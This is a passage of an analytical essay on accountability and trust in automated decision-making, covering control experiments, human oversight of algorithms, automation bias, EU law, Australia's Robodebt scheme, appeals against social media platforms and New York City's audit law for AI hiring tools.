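O'Neill would keep accountability but change its form. Under her alternative, "intelligent accountability", institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves within a framework of financial and other reporting. Their reports would not be fully standardised, because much of what matters in a school or hospital is hard to measure. Professionals would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence. The Seattle food inspectors who scored the same kitchens and then discussed their differences did something similar, although they were colleagues,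 not outsiders.

Experienced judges are expensive, and they may be too generous to people they respect. O'Neill notes that people who say they no longer trust doctors cite Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. Many of his patients and colleagues had thought highly of him. David Spiegelhalter and colleagues showed in 2003 that routinely monitoring the number of deaths among his patients, a crude statistic of the kind O'Neill distrusts, could have raised the alarm years before his arrest. The damage she describes comes mostly from attaching money and rankings to such figures, which gives people a reason to manipulate them.

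### When control looks like an accusation

Checks may also make people work less hard, by telling them that somebody thinks badly of them. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with a game for two players, who can be called the worker and the boss. The worker starts with 120 points and can give any number of them to the boss, who receives two points for each one given. A selfish worker would give nothing. Before the worker chooses, the boss can either leave the decision free or impose a minimum. Different groups played with different minimums, and the workers gave these average amounts:

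| Minimum the boss could impose | Average given when left free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The minimum forced selfish workers to give something, but most workers who would have given more than the minimum reduced their contributions. When the minimum was low, bosses lost more from the generous workers than they gained from the selfish ones. Only the highest minimum left bosses better off. When asked, most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

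Later experiments found weaker effects. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. Many workers again gave less when the boss controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the boss gained from the minimum. Control therefore seems to offend some people, but it does not necessarily leave employers worse off.

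It also matters who imposes the minimum. In another version of the original experiment, workers gave more when the rules of the game set the minimum than when a boss chose to impose the same one. In a later experiment by other researchers, the minimum no longer discouraged giving when it bound both players. This supports the idea behind structured distrust, that a check applied to everyone is not an accusation against anyone.

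The game still differs from an audit, because the boss restricts what the worker can do but inspects nothing afterwards, and the players are strangers who meet once. A nurse who gets monthly inspection visits for ten years may feel distrusted even though every other nurse gets them too.

### How finding faults can lower trust

Members of the public who neither do the work being checked nor lose a case learn about checks mainly from published reports. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow (2022) warn that outside review will not create trust if people distrust the reviewers, and that disclosure to people who are already suspicious can increase misunderstanding. O'Neill had similarly argued that publishing more information helps only if people trust whoever sorts and assesses it for them, and that officials who know their words will become public may write blander and less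 honest reports.

Disclosing errors can also make a good institution look bad. Suppose two benefit offices each get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. One has a thorough checker who finds 80 of the errors, and the other has a careless one who finds 20. If both offices publish and correct what they find, the first appears to make four times as many mistakes, although it leaves only 20 people with a wrong decision and the other leaves 80. A reader who compares the published error counts will trust the office that leaves more errors uncorrected. To avoid this, the offices would have to publish how they chose which cases to check and how many errors, planted deliberately to test the checkers, were caught. Readers would also have to understand why that information matters.

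The same thing can happen with software. Dwork and Minow cite an experiment in which people who could give feedback to an AI system trusted it less, perhaps because they saw how much it got wrong. Donald Honeycutt, Mahsan Nourani and Eric Ragan reported such a result in 2020 for a simulated system that detected objects in photographs. Trust fell whether or not the system became more accurate in response to the feedback.

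A fall in trust is harmful only if it goes further than the system's faults justify. People who had thought the system nearly perfect were right to think less of it. Trust can also recover if people see somebody fixing the faults. Dwork and Minow give the example of X-rays, which the public distrusted until regulation, professional training and safety standards were introduced. But patients could also see that X-rays were useful, so it is unclear how much of their trust came from regulation.

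### Why people may reasonably distrust a certified AI system

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that people should keep some distrust of an AI system even after it passes a check. They imagine a health insurer that uses an AI system, certified by independent agencies, to estimate people's risk of illness and raises their premiums accordingly. A customer may still distrust the system because the insurer would earn more if it overestimated her risk, because she cannot see how it arrived at her score, or because she thinks a machine should not make such a decision. The certificate does not address her objection because it covers the system's design and not what the insurer does with it.

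The argument draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger. People take a risk when they make a choice that may turn out badly, and they face a danger when the harm comes from outside their control. The insurer takes a risk when it decides to use the system, and it can test the system, compare it with others and drop it if it performs badly. The customer had no part in that decision, so for her the system is a danger. Luhmann connects trust only with risk, and Paaßen and colleagues infer that it makes little sense to ask customers like her to trust the system. They can still look critically at the institution that uses it.

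People can have a healthy distrust of a system and still accept some of what it produces. A doctor can trust a program to find tumours in the kind of scan it was trained on and distrust its results on any other kind. The psychological research the paper reviews suggests that a distrustful frame of mind helps people in unusual situations, where their routines fail. But it can also lead them to disbelieve things that are true, so it helps only when there is something wrong to find.

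The customer's three reasons call for different responses. An outside body could compare the insurer's scores with the illnesses its customers later had. If the scores were not too high, she would have less reason to worry about the insurer's motives. An explanation of her own score would help with the second reason. No audit can answer the third, because it concerns whether the insurer should use such a system at all. If the insurer responds to that with another certificate, it has misunderstood her, and she may reasonably trust it less.

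### Should checks stay in the background?

Sztompka's second claim was that checks support trust best when they stay in the background and people use them sparingly. None of the surveys or experiments above varied how often checks took place and measured the effect on trust, so none tests this claim directly. They do suggest that he was partly right about the people under review. Frequent checks can take time away from their work, as O'Neill argues, and a check that somebody chooses to impose can feel like an accusation. But frequency seems to matter less than whether the check singles people out and how much work it makes for them. A single unexplained inspection of one teacher may offend her more than a yearly inspection of the whole staff.

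The claim applies less well to the people affected by decisions. If Tyler is even partly right, a claimant who has lost her benefit wants to tell her side to someone who listens, and she can't do that through an appeal body she never hears about. She needs a check she can see and use, even if most other claimants never think about it. Similarly, the insurer's customer cannot tell whether her distrust is still justified if the safeguard works entirely out of sight.

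## Human review of automated decisions and the right to appeal them

Human review is the safeguard lawmakers most often promise people when software makes or shapes decisions about them. Either a caseworker looks at the software's recommendation before the office acts on it, or a reviewer reconsiders the decision after the person affected complains.

### Two kinds of overseer

Laux calls the caseworker a first-degree overseer because her judgment can affect the initial decision. The reviewer is a second-degree overseer, who can only correct a decision after it has been made. In a fully automated system, such as one that blocks suspicious card payments, nobody judges individual cases in advance. The designers set how suspicious a payment must look before it is blocked, and everyone else can intervene only after the system has decided.

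A first-degree overseer can stop a bad decision before it hurts anyone. But she usually sees the machine's answer before forming her own, like the nurses who double-checked doses after hearing the first nurse's calculation. A second-degree overseer can go back to the original evidence. But unless someone selects cases at random, he sees only the ones people bring to him, and by then the claimant may have gone months without money.

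Either overseer may lack the skill for the job or have a reason to do it badly, so Laux wants structured distrust to cover the overseers as well. He condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six and leaves most of the detail to each institution. These rules show what the six could require:

| Principle | What it guards against | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Taking it for granted that oversight works | An agency may not use a tool until it has published tests of how well its staff catch the tool's errors |
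| Periodical mandates | Auditors who grow close to a client | An outside auditor must give up the client after a fixed number of years |
| Collective decisions | One corrupt or careless overseer | Two people must confirm a match by a remote facial recognition system |
| Limited competence of institutions | An oversight body that enlarges its own power | The body that certifies a tool may not decide complaints about the certificate |
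| Justiciability and accountability | Overseers who answer to nobody | A person harmed by careless oversight can complain to a regulator or go to court |
| Transparency | A human who is there only for show | The agency must disclose whether a person examined the case and how its reviewers perform in tests |

The EU's AI Act already includes the two-person rule. Laux expects the principles to work better against bad motives than against lack of skill. He sees a limit to the first principle, because an agency can count the injuries its overseers prevented but can't score their fairness until someone decides what outcome would have been fair.

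### Green's case against human oversight

The rule about publishing tests comes from the American scholar Ben Green, who thinks most overseers would fail them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All 41 rely on people being able to tell when a machine is wrong, but Green argues that most of the evidence shows they can't.

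One kind of failure is automation bias, in which people defer to a machine and look less carefully themselves. Police officers in London who were supposed to check a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Years of practice gave only partial protection, although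 doctors might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

People also reject good advice. American judges often overrule a risk score that favours releasing a defendant before trial, and Green cites evidence that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Giving people the power to override a tool helps only if they use it in the right cases. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a caseworker overrides one recommendation in ten but chooses which ones to override no better than chance. She corrects 10 errors but replaces 90 correct recommendations with wrong ones, raising the total from 100 errors to 180. Yet some official guidance treats frequent disagreement as a sign that oversight is real.

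In the studies Green cites, automation bias persisted after the usual remedies of training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations, another common remedy, sometimes led people to trust wrong recommendations more. He thinks the reviewer's job is inherently difficult, since an office usually buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

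Green's second objection is that promising oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the people with the least control over it. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green points out that there's no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any decision.

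He wants an agency to justify in writing why it needs a tool at all, include evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using the tool. He does not conclude that agencies should let machines decide alone.

### Experiments that support or qualify Green

An experiment by the European Commission's researchers supports him. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were equally likely to follow the advice of either system. In interviews, professionals often put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so some of them may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it.

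But experiments may exaggerate automation bias when their participants are unlike the people who do the work in practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers paid by the task who had no stake in the answer, for instance when guessing whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their own work. The other three studies of this kind did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

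Research in courtrooms supports the same conclusion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on AI and judges, reports that the first randomised field trial of a risk score, covering 1,891 cases, found no effect, and that in another study the influence of such scores declined over time. The review treats these findings as reassurance about automation bias. The reassurance is fairly weak, because the trial involved only one judge, and a judge who ignores a tool isn't overseeing it. Judges may also disagree with a tool for reasons other than error. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes judges who were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. The scores may have been accurate predictions, but the judges were also considering how much punishment a young person deserves.

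The strongest evidence against Green comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in an American county. Teams of about five social workers there decide within minutes which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they did in at least 73% of the decisions. Children whose teams could consult a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

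The workers didn't automatically follow the score, and they didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that because the score summed up a family's history, the workers could focus on what had changed since. They also knew what the caller had just reported, which was not an input to the algorithm. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They calculated this comparison rather than testing it, because the county could not legally or practically leave the decisions to software.

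Doctors have also done reasonably well when working with a language model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually caught such statements, and cases handled with the model contained fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists did the counting, so the 6.5% excludes any false statements they missed.

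Green's conclusion is therefore too broad. People who know the work and have information that the tool lacks can improve on it, especially in a team. His conclusion is better supported for a clerk whose only task is to approve the machine's output, and the clerk's employer can make her job harder still. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a program that recommends whether someone qualifies for benefits. Caseworkers have the final say, but one participant feared that they were short of time and had to write a justification for quality inspectors to check whenever they departed from the recommendation. A tired caseworker is likely to agree with the program if disagreeing takes much more work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a tool should not harm someone's career, and that training should include cases where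 the tool is known to be wrong.

### The reassuring human

Laux cites research suggesting that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, and warns that this extra trust is misplaced if the human's oversight is ineffective.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested the effect of human involvement at one of Germany's largest savings banks. A machine learning model wrote advice about investing in personal loans, and bankers then revised it and had the final say. Customers were randomly given the model's own advice, the bankers' version labelled as coming from both, or the bankers' version labelled as coming only from a human. They moved further towards the advice when it came from a banker and the model together than when it came from the model alone, especially for risky investments. They followed the bankers' version about equally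 under either label, so they didn't seem to think that a banker with a model was better than a banker alone. An online follow-up experiment traced the effect to emotional trust and found no sign that people expected higher-quality advice.

The bankers' changes did not make the advice worse on average, and customers gained by relying on it more. But customers could not see what the banker had done. A banker who approved every recommendation without reading it would presumably have reassured them just as much, which gives a company a reason to hire a human just so it can say that a human reviewed the advice.

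### Rights to review and explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the model for many of the laws Green surveyed. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. National or EU law can authorise other exceptions.

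The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could hire someone to approve whatever the software recommends. Data protection authorities say the human's involvement must be more than token. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. In 2025 it held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually used to reach an automated decision about them.

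A right to appeal is worth little without an explanation of the decision. Katyal (2026), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts the case of a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities. Her public funding for care fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began to use a secret algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. She could object that the new sum was too small, but not show where the calculation had gone wrong, because nobody would tell her which factors it used. A federal court agreed that this violated her right to due process.

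The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, although awareness alone did little good in the studies Green cites. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Someone who oversees a hiring tool therefore has to apply discrimination law, which depends heavily on context, as well as compare the tool's results with the developer's statistics.

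Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in employment, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The same law relaxed the duty to train staff, so organisations must support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level.

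Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must tell them what part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't give them a right to have the decision changed. It has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because it is outside the chapter that the EU postponed. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

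### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare department ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. It calculated debts with a simple division and used no machine learning. People who received a wrong debt notice in the late 2010s had a right to have it corrected.

Benefits in Australia depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The scheme spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had declared at the time. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed unemployment benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Spreading his A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gave A$1,000 for each. He would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment, and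 the department could ask for nearly all of his benefit back.

Officials had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for pay records. The new scheme took most of this work away from them, which removed the first-degree overseer, and put the burden of proof on claimants. People had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they didn't answer or couldn't find the records, the department used the average to calculate the debt. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

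The tribunal members who reviewed the department's decisions did their job. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove the debt rather than leave the claimant to disprove it. He ruled the same way in several more cases that year, as did other members. The scheme nevertheless continued until November 2019.

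The rulings failed to stop the department from using the method because each one cancelled or changed a single person's debt. The tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions on benefits, so other claimants and their lawyers had no way to learn that it had rejected the method. The department could have appealed to the second tier, which did publish, but it accepted the rulings and applied the same method to everyone else. It also had no reliable system for telling senior officials about important rulings.

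A faulty formula makes the same mistake every time, unlike a biased judge, who may err in one case and not the next. One successful appeal against a formula is therefore evidence about every other case, but that evidence is lost if the office treats the appeal as concerning only the person who made it. A federal judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people under its automated Robodebt scheme. If 1% of them had appealed and won, and each win had cancelled only that person's debt, more than 428,000 people would still have faced unlawful claims.

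Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato each took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. After Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the judge nothing to decide, much as American health insurers reverse denials before an independent reviewer sees the case. The department cancelled Amato's debt too, but it had already seized her tax refund, and she continued her case. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. It has since repaid hundreds of millions of dollars, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

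In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that ministers approved left out this advice. In 2017 officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. Mothers told the commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

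Some officials knew about the legal problem and kept it from the people who could have acted, so better software would not have fixed this. The commission's recommendations included that departments track tribunal rulings that raise wider legal questions, that the tribunal publish such rulings even from its first tier, and that a public body audit automated decisions. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions.

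### Outside appeals against social media platforms

Social media platforms make far more automated decisions than any welfare office, mostly about which posts to remove. Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a user who disagrees with such a decision can take it to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, though the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The user pays little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fee and normally can't recover it from the user, even if the platform wins.

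According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, one of the largest, reported nearly 10,000 disputes and more than 1,500 decisions in roughly its first year, with over three-quarters of the decisions going against the platform. But it rules for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed post, so its rate partly depends on how well platforms cooperate. As with the insurers' reversal rates, neither figure shows how often the first decision was wrong, and disputes are very few compared with the millions of posts that platforms remove.

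The platform pays for the review, but the user chooses which certified body does it, whereas the factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. A body with a reputation for siding with users should therefore attract more cases and more fees. This doesn't necessarily mean that the bodies are biased, but a regulator could find out by giving a random sample of closed disputes to a second body that doesn't know the first one's decision. The regulator could also check whether the reversals share a cause, such as a faulty filter that is still removing other people's posts, which the Australian department failed to do with its defeats.

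### Should courts defer to audited systems?

The flaw in the averaging that Carney reviewed was easy to see, but few judges who review automated government decisions can evaluate a machine learning model. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Courts used to defer to agencies on technical questions because the agencies had the experts. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes "deference to audit", under which an agency would earn this deference for its AI tools by having them audited against set standards. A court would then presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable, and would be more sceptical of an agency that had skipped the audit.

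The agency would have to keep a dossier on each important system, covering what the system does, the data behind it, its error rates for different groups of people, attempts to make it fail, and every change since. If an update noticeably altered who received a benefit, the agency would have to give public notice, because it had in effect changed the rule. Caputo would also audit the human overseers, since an official who approves recommendations faster than anyone could read them, or who never overrides one, is probably not reviewing them.

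A court that asked only whether an agency had a checking programme could be misled. It would have been impressed by the Board of Veterans' Appeals, for example, with its 94% accuracy rate. Caputo recognises that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share its blind spots, so he adds outside auditors, such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central reviewer for the most consequential systems. The proposal depends on these outsiders, who would need more technical staff than they have.

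An audit also describes a system's overall performance, so it can't settle one person's appeal. If a tool is right in 97% of cases, a court has good reason to let the agency keep using it, but a claimant may still be among the other 3%. Caputo would let people challenge an audited system by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but few benefit claimants can hire someone to find one. Courts would do better to presume only that the system is generally reliable, and to let each claimant show from her own records that it got her case wrong.

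The dossier would have helped with one of Robodebt's two problems. Testing the averages against a few hundred people's real payslips would have shown how often they were wrong. The other problem was that the law didn't allow averaging, which an accuracy audit can't reveal. Caputo's presumption covers only technical matters, and since 2024 American courts have interpreted the law without deferring to agencies.

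A court that finds a flaw in an automated system must also decide what to do about the system's other decisions. Cancelling them all could leave millions of people unsure where they stand, including many the flaw did not affect. Caputo would often let the decisions stand while the agency repairs the system, but he accepts that a court may need to cancel them if the system has systematically denied people benefits they were owed.

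He also says the whole plan will fail unless audits become cheaper relative to the systems they cover. An agency can lower the cost by reusing one audit for thousands of decisions and automating parts of the next. But if audit costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, he concedes, the dossier will only add paperwork for agencies that already have too much.

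## Audits of AI decision tools: hiring in New York and high-risk systems in Europe

Caputo's plan for audited government systems is a proposal, but since 2023 New York City law has required audits of AI tools that score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or promotion.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce it on July 5, 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants for a job in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased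 risk for employers* (2026).

The audit centres on the impact ratio, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

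The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group (the "four-fifths rule"). But New York only requires employers to report their ratios, as *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out. DCWP's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the audit finds. In one of the agency's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

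It might break other laws, though. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise explicitly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them (National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). The federal government is moving away from this principle. In June 2026 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the federal guidelines on such effects conflict with the Civil Rights Act. New York and 13 other states replied in September that they would keep enforcing it (National Law Review's *Fourteen States Remind Employers*). A published ratio of 0.67 could therefore help a rejected applicant sue under state law, which gives employers with bad results a strong reason not to publish them.

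### Employers decide whether the law applies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. The good ratios are also hard to interpret. Employers with bad results may have stopped using their tools, which would be a success for the law, or decided they didn't have to publish.

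The city's definition makes it easy for an employer to conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and experience 20%, the law doesn't apply, even though a low score will rule out many candidates. Europe's data protection law has a similar loophole for decisions that are not "solely" automated, but a European court has narrowed it. In New York, outsiders rarely see how an employer weighs its criteria.

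### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a report on DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff had tested the city's telephone line by calling with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The testers knew where each call should go, so the calls worked like the fake weapons in airport baggage scans.

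DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. These violations were unconfirmed, and one company may have accounted for several, so the report doesn't show how many of the companies broke the law.

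The sample could also make compliance look better than it was. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them because they had published audits. The sample therefore left out employers that use a tool but publish no audit.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. But it had received very few complaints, and most of the test calls had been misrouted, so it had little basis for judging how many employers complied. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the potential violations in the report. The first two steps might have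 helped it find the employers missing from its sample.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become much more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In September 2026 he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, and the agency reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. On October 1 DCWP and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm (Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026)).

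It is less clear how much of this effort will go into hiring tools. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the ones they use, but its discussion of Local Law 144 cites no case under that law. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists no change to the rules on hiring tools before July 2027, although the agency has since proposed other AI rules that weren't on the agenda. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* still said that enforcement of the law "will begin" in July 2023, and the latest public event it listed was from May 2023. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools affect employees.

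Levine has the power to subpoena records. His new division could pick large employers at random and ask which tools they use and how much weight they give the results. This would let the division test employers' claims that they are exempt without waiting for a complaint.

### Why applicants rarely complain

An employer can put its notice on the careers page of its website without mentioning a particular job, so an applicant who comes through a recruitment site may never see it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which someone who received no notice is unlikely to know.

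A better notice would solve only part of this problem. A disability claimant may spot the error in her own case, but a woman rejected by a hiring tool can't tell from her own rejection that the tool passed, say, 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Finding this kind of bias requires comparing hundreds of applications, which is a good reason to require audits and not to rely on complaints to enforce them.

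### What the impact ratio leaves out

The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. They also don't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so software that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 if the groups were large. A low ratio doesn't prove that the tool is unfair, because a larger share of one group's applicants may be qualified for the job.

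Using the median can hide a large disparity among the highest scores. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, it interviews 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. An audit of the scores need not report this second ratio.

Employers that use the same tool may share an audit if each gives the auditor its own data, but pooling the data can hide one employer's results. Suppose the employer that selected 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women joins nine others, each of which selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The pooled rates are 30% for men and 29% for women, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.97 instead of 0.67.

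The ratios are also unreliable for small groups. In another of DCWP's worked examples, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90, so the 0.79 is weak evidence of bias. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women did, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but a tool could then reject nearly everyone in a small group for years without anyone calculating the ratio.

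The law also doesn't specify whether the auditor must examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Even if a tool has a good ratio, the recruiter who receives its recommendations may reject most of the women it selected. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the law's problems. They work for a firm that built software to automate these audits, so they have an interest in such laws but also know the practical difficulties.

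DCWP does not approve auditors, and the employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays them. The law bars auditors from having a financial interest in either, but it doesn't provide for anyone to repeat their calculations.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different rules in two other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about their AI tools from October 2027. Neither state requires audits, though Connecticut courts may take an employer's own tests for bias into account. A rejected applicant in Illinois therefore has a clear legal claim but may have no published figures to support it. An applicant in New York may have such figures only because her employer chose to admit that the law applied.

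### Who assesses high-risk systems in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system such as a hiring tool must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the legal requirements before selling it. These requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. A maker who finds that a hiring tool fails them may not sell it, even if the maker publishes the result.

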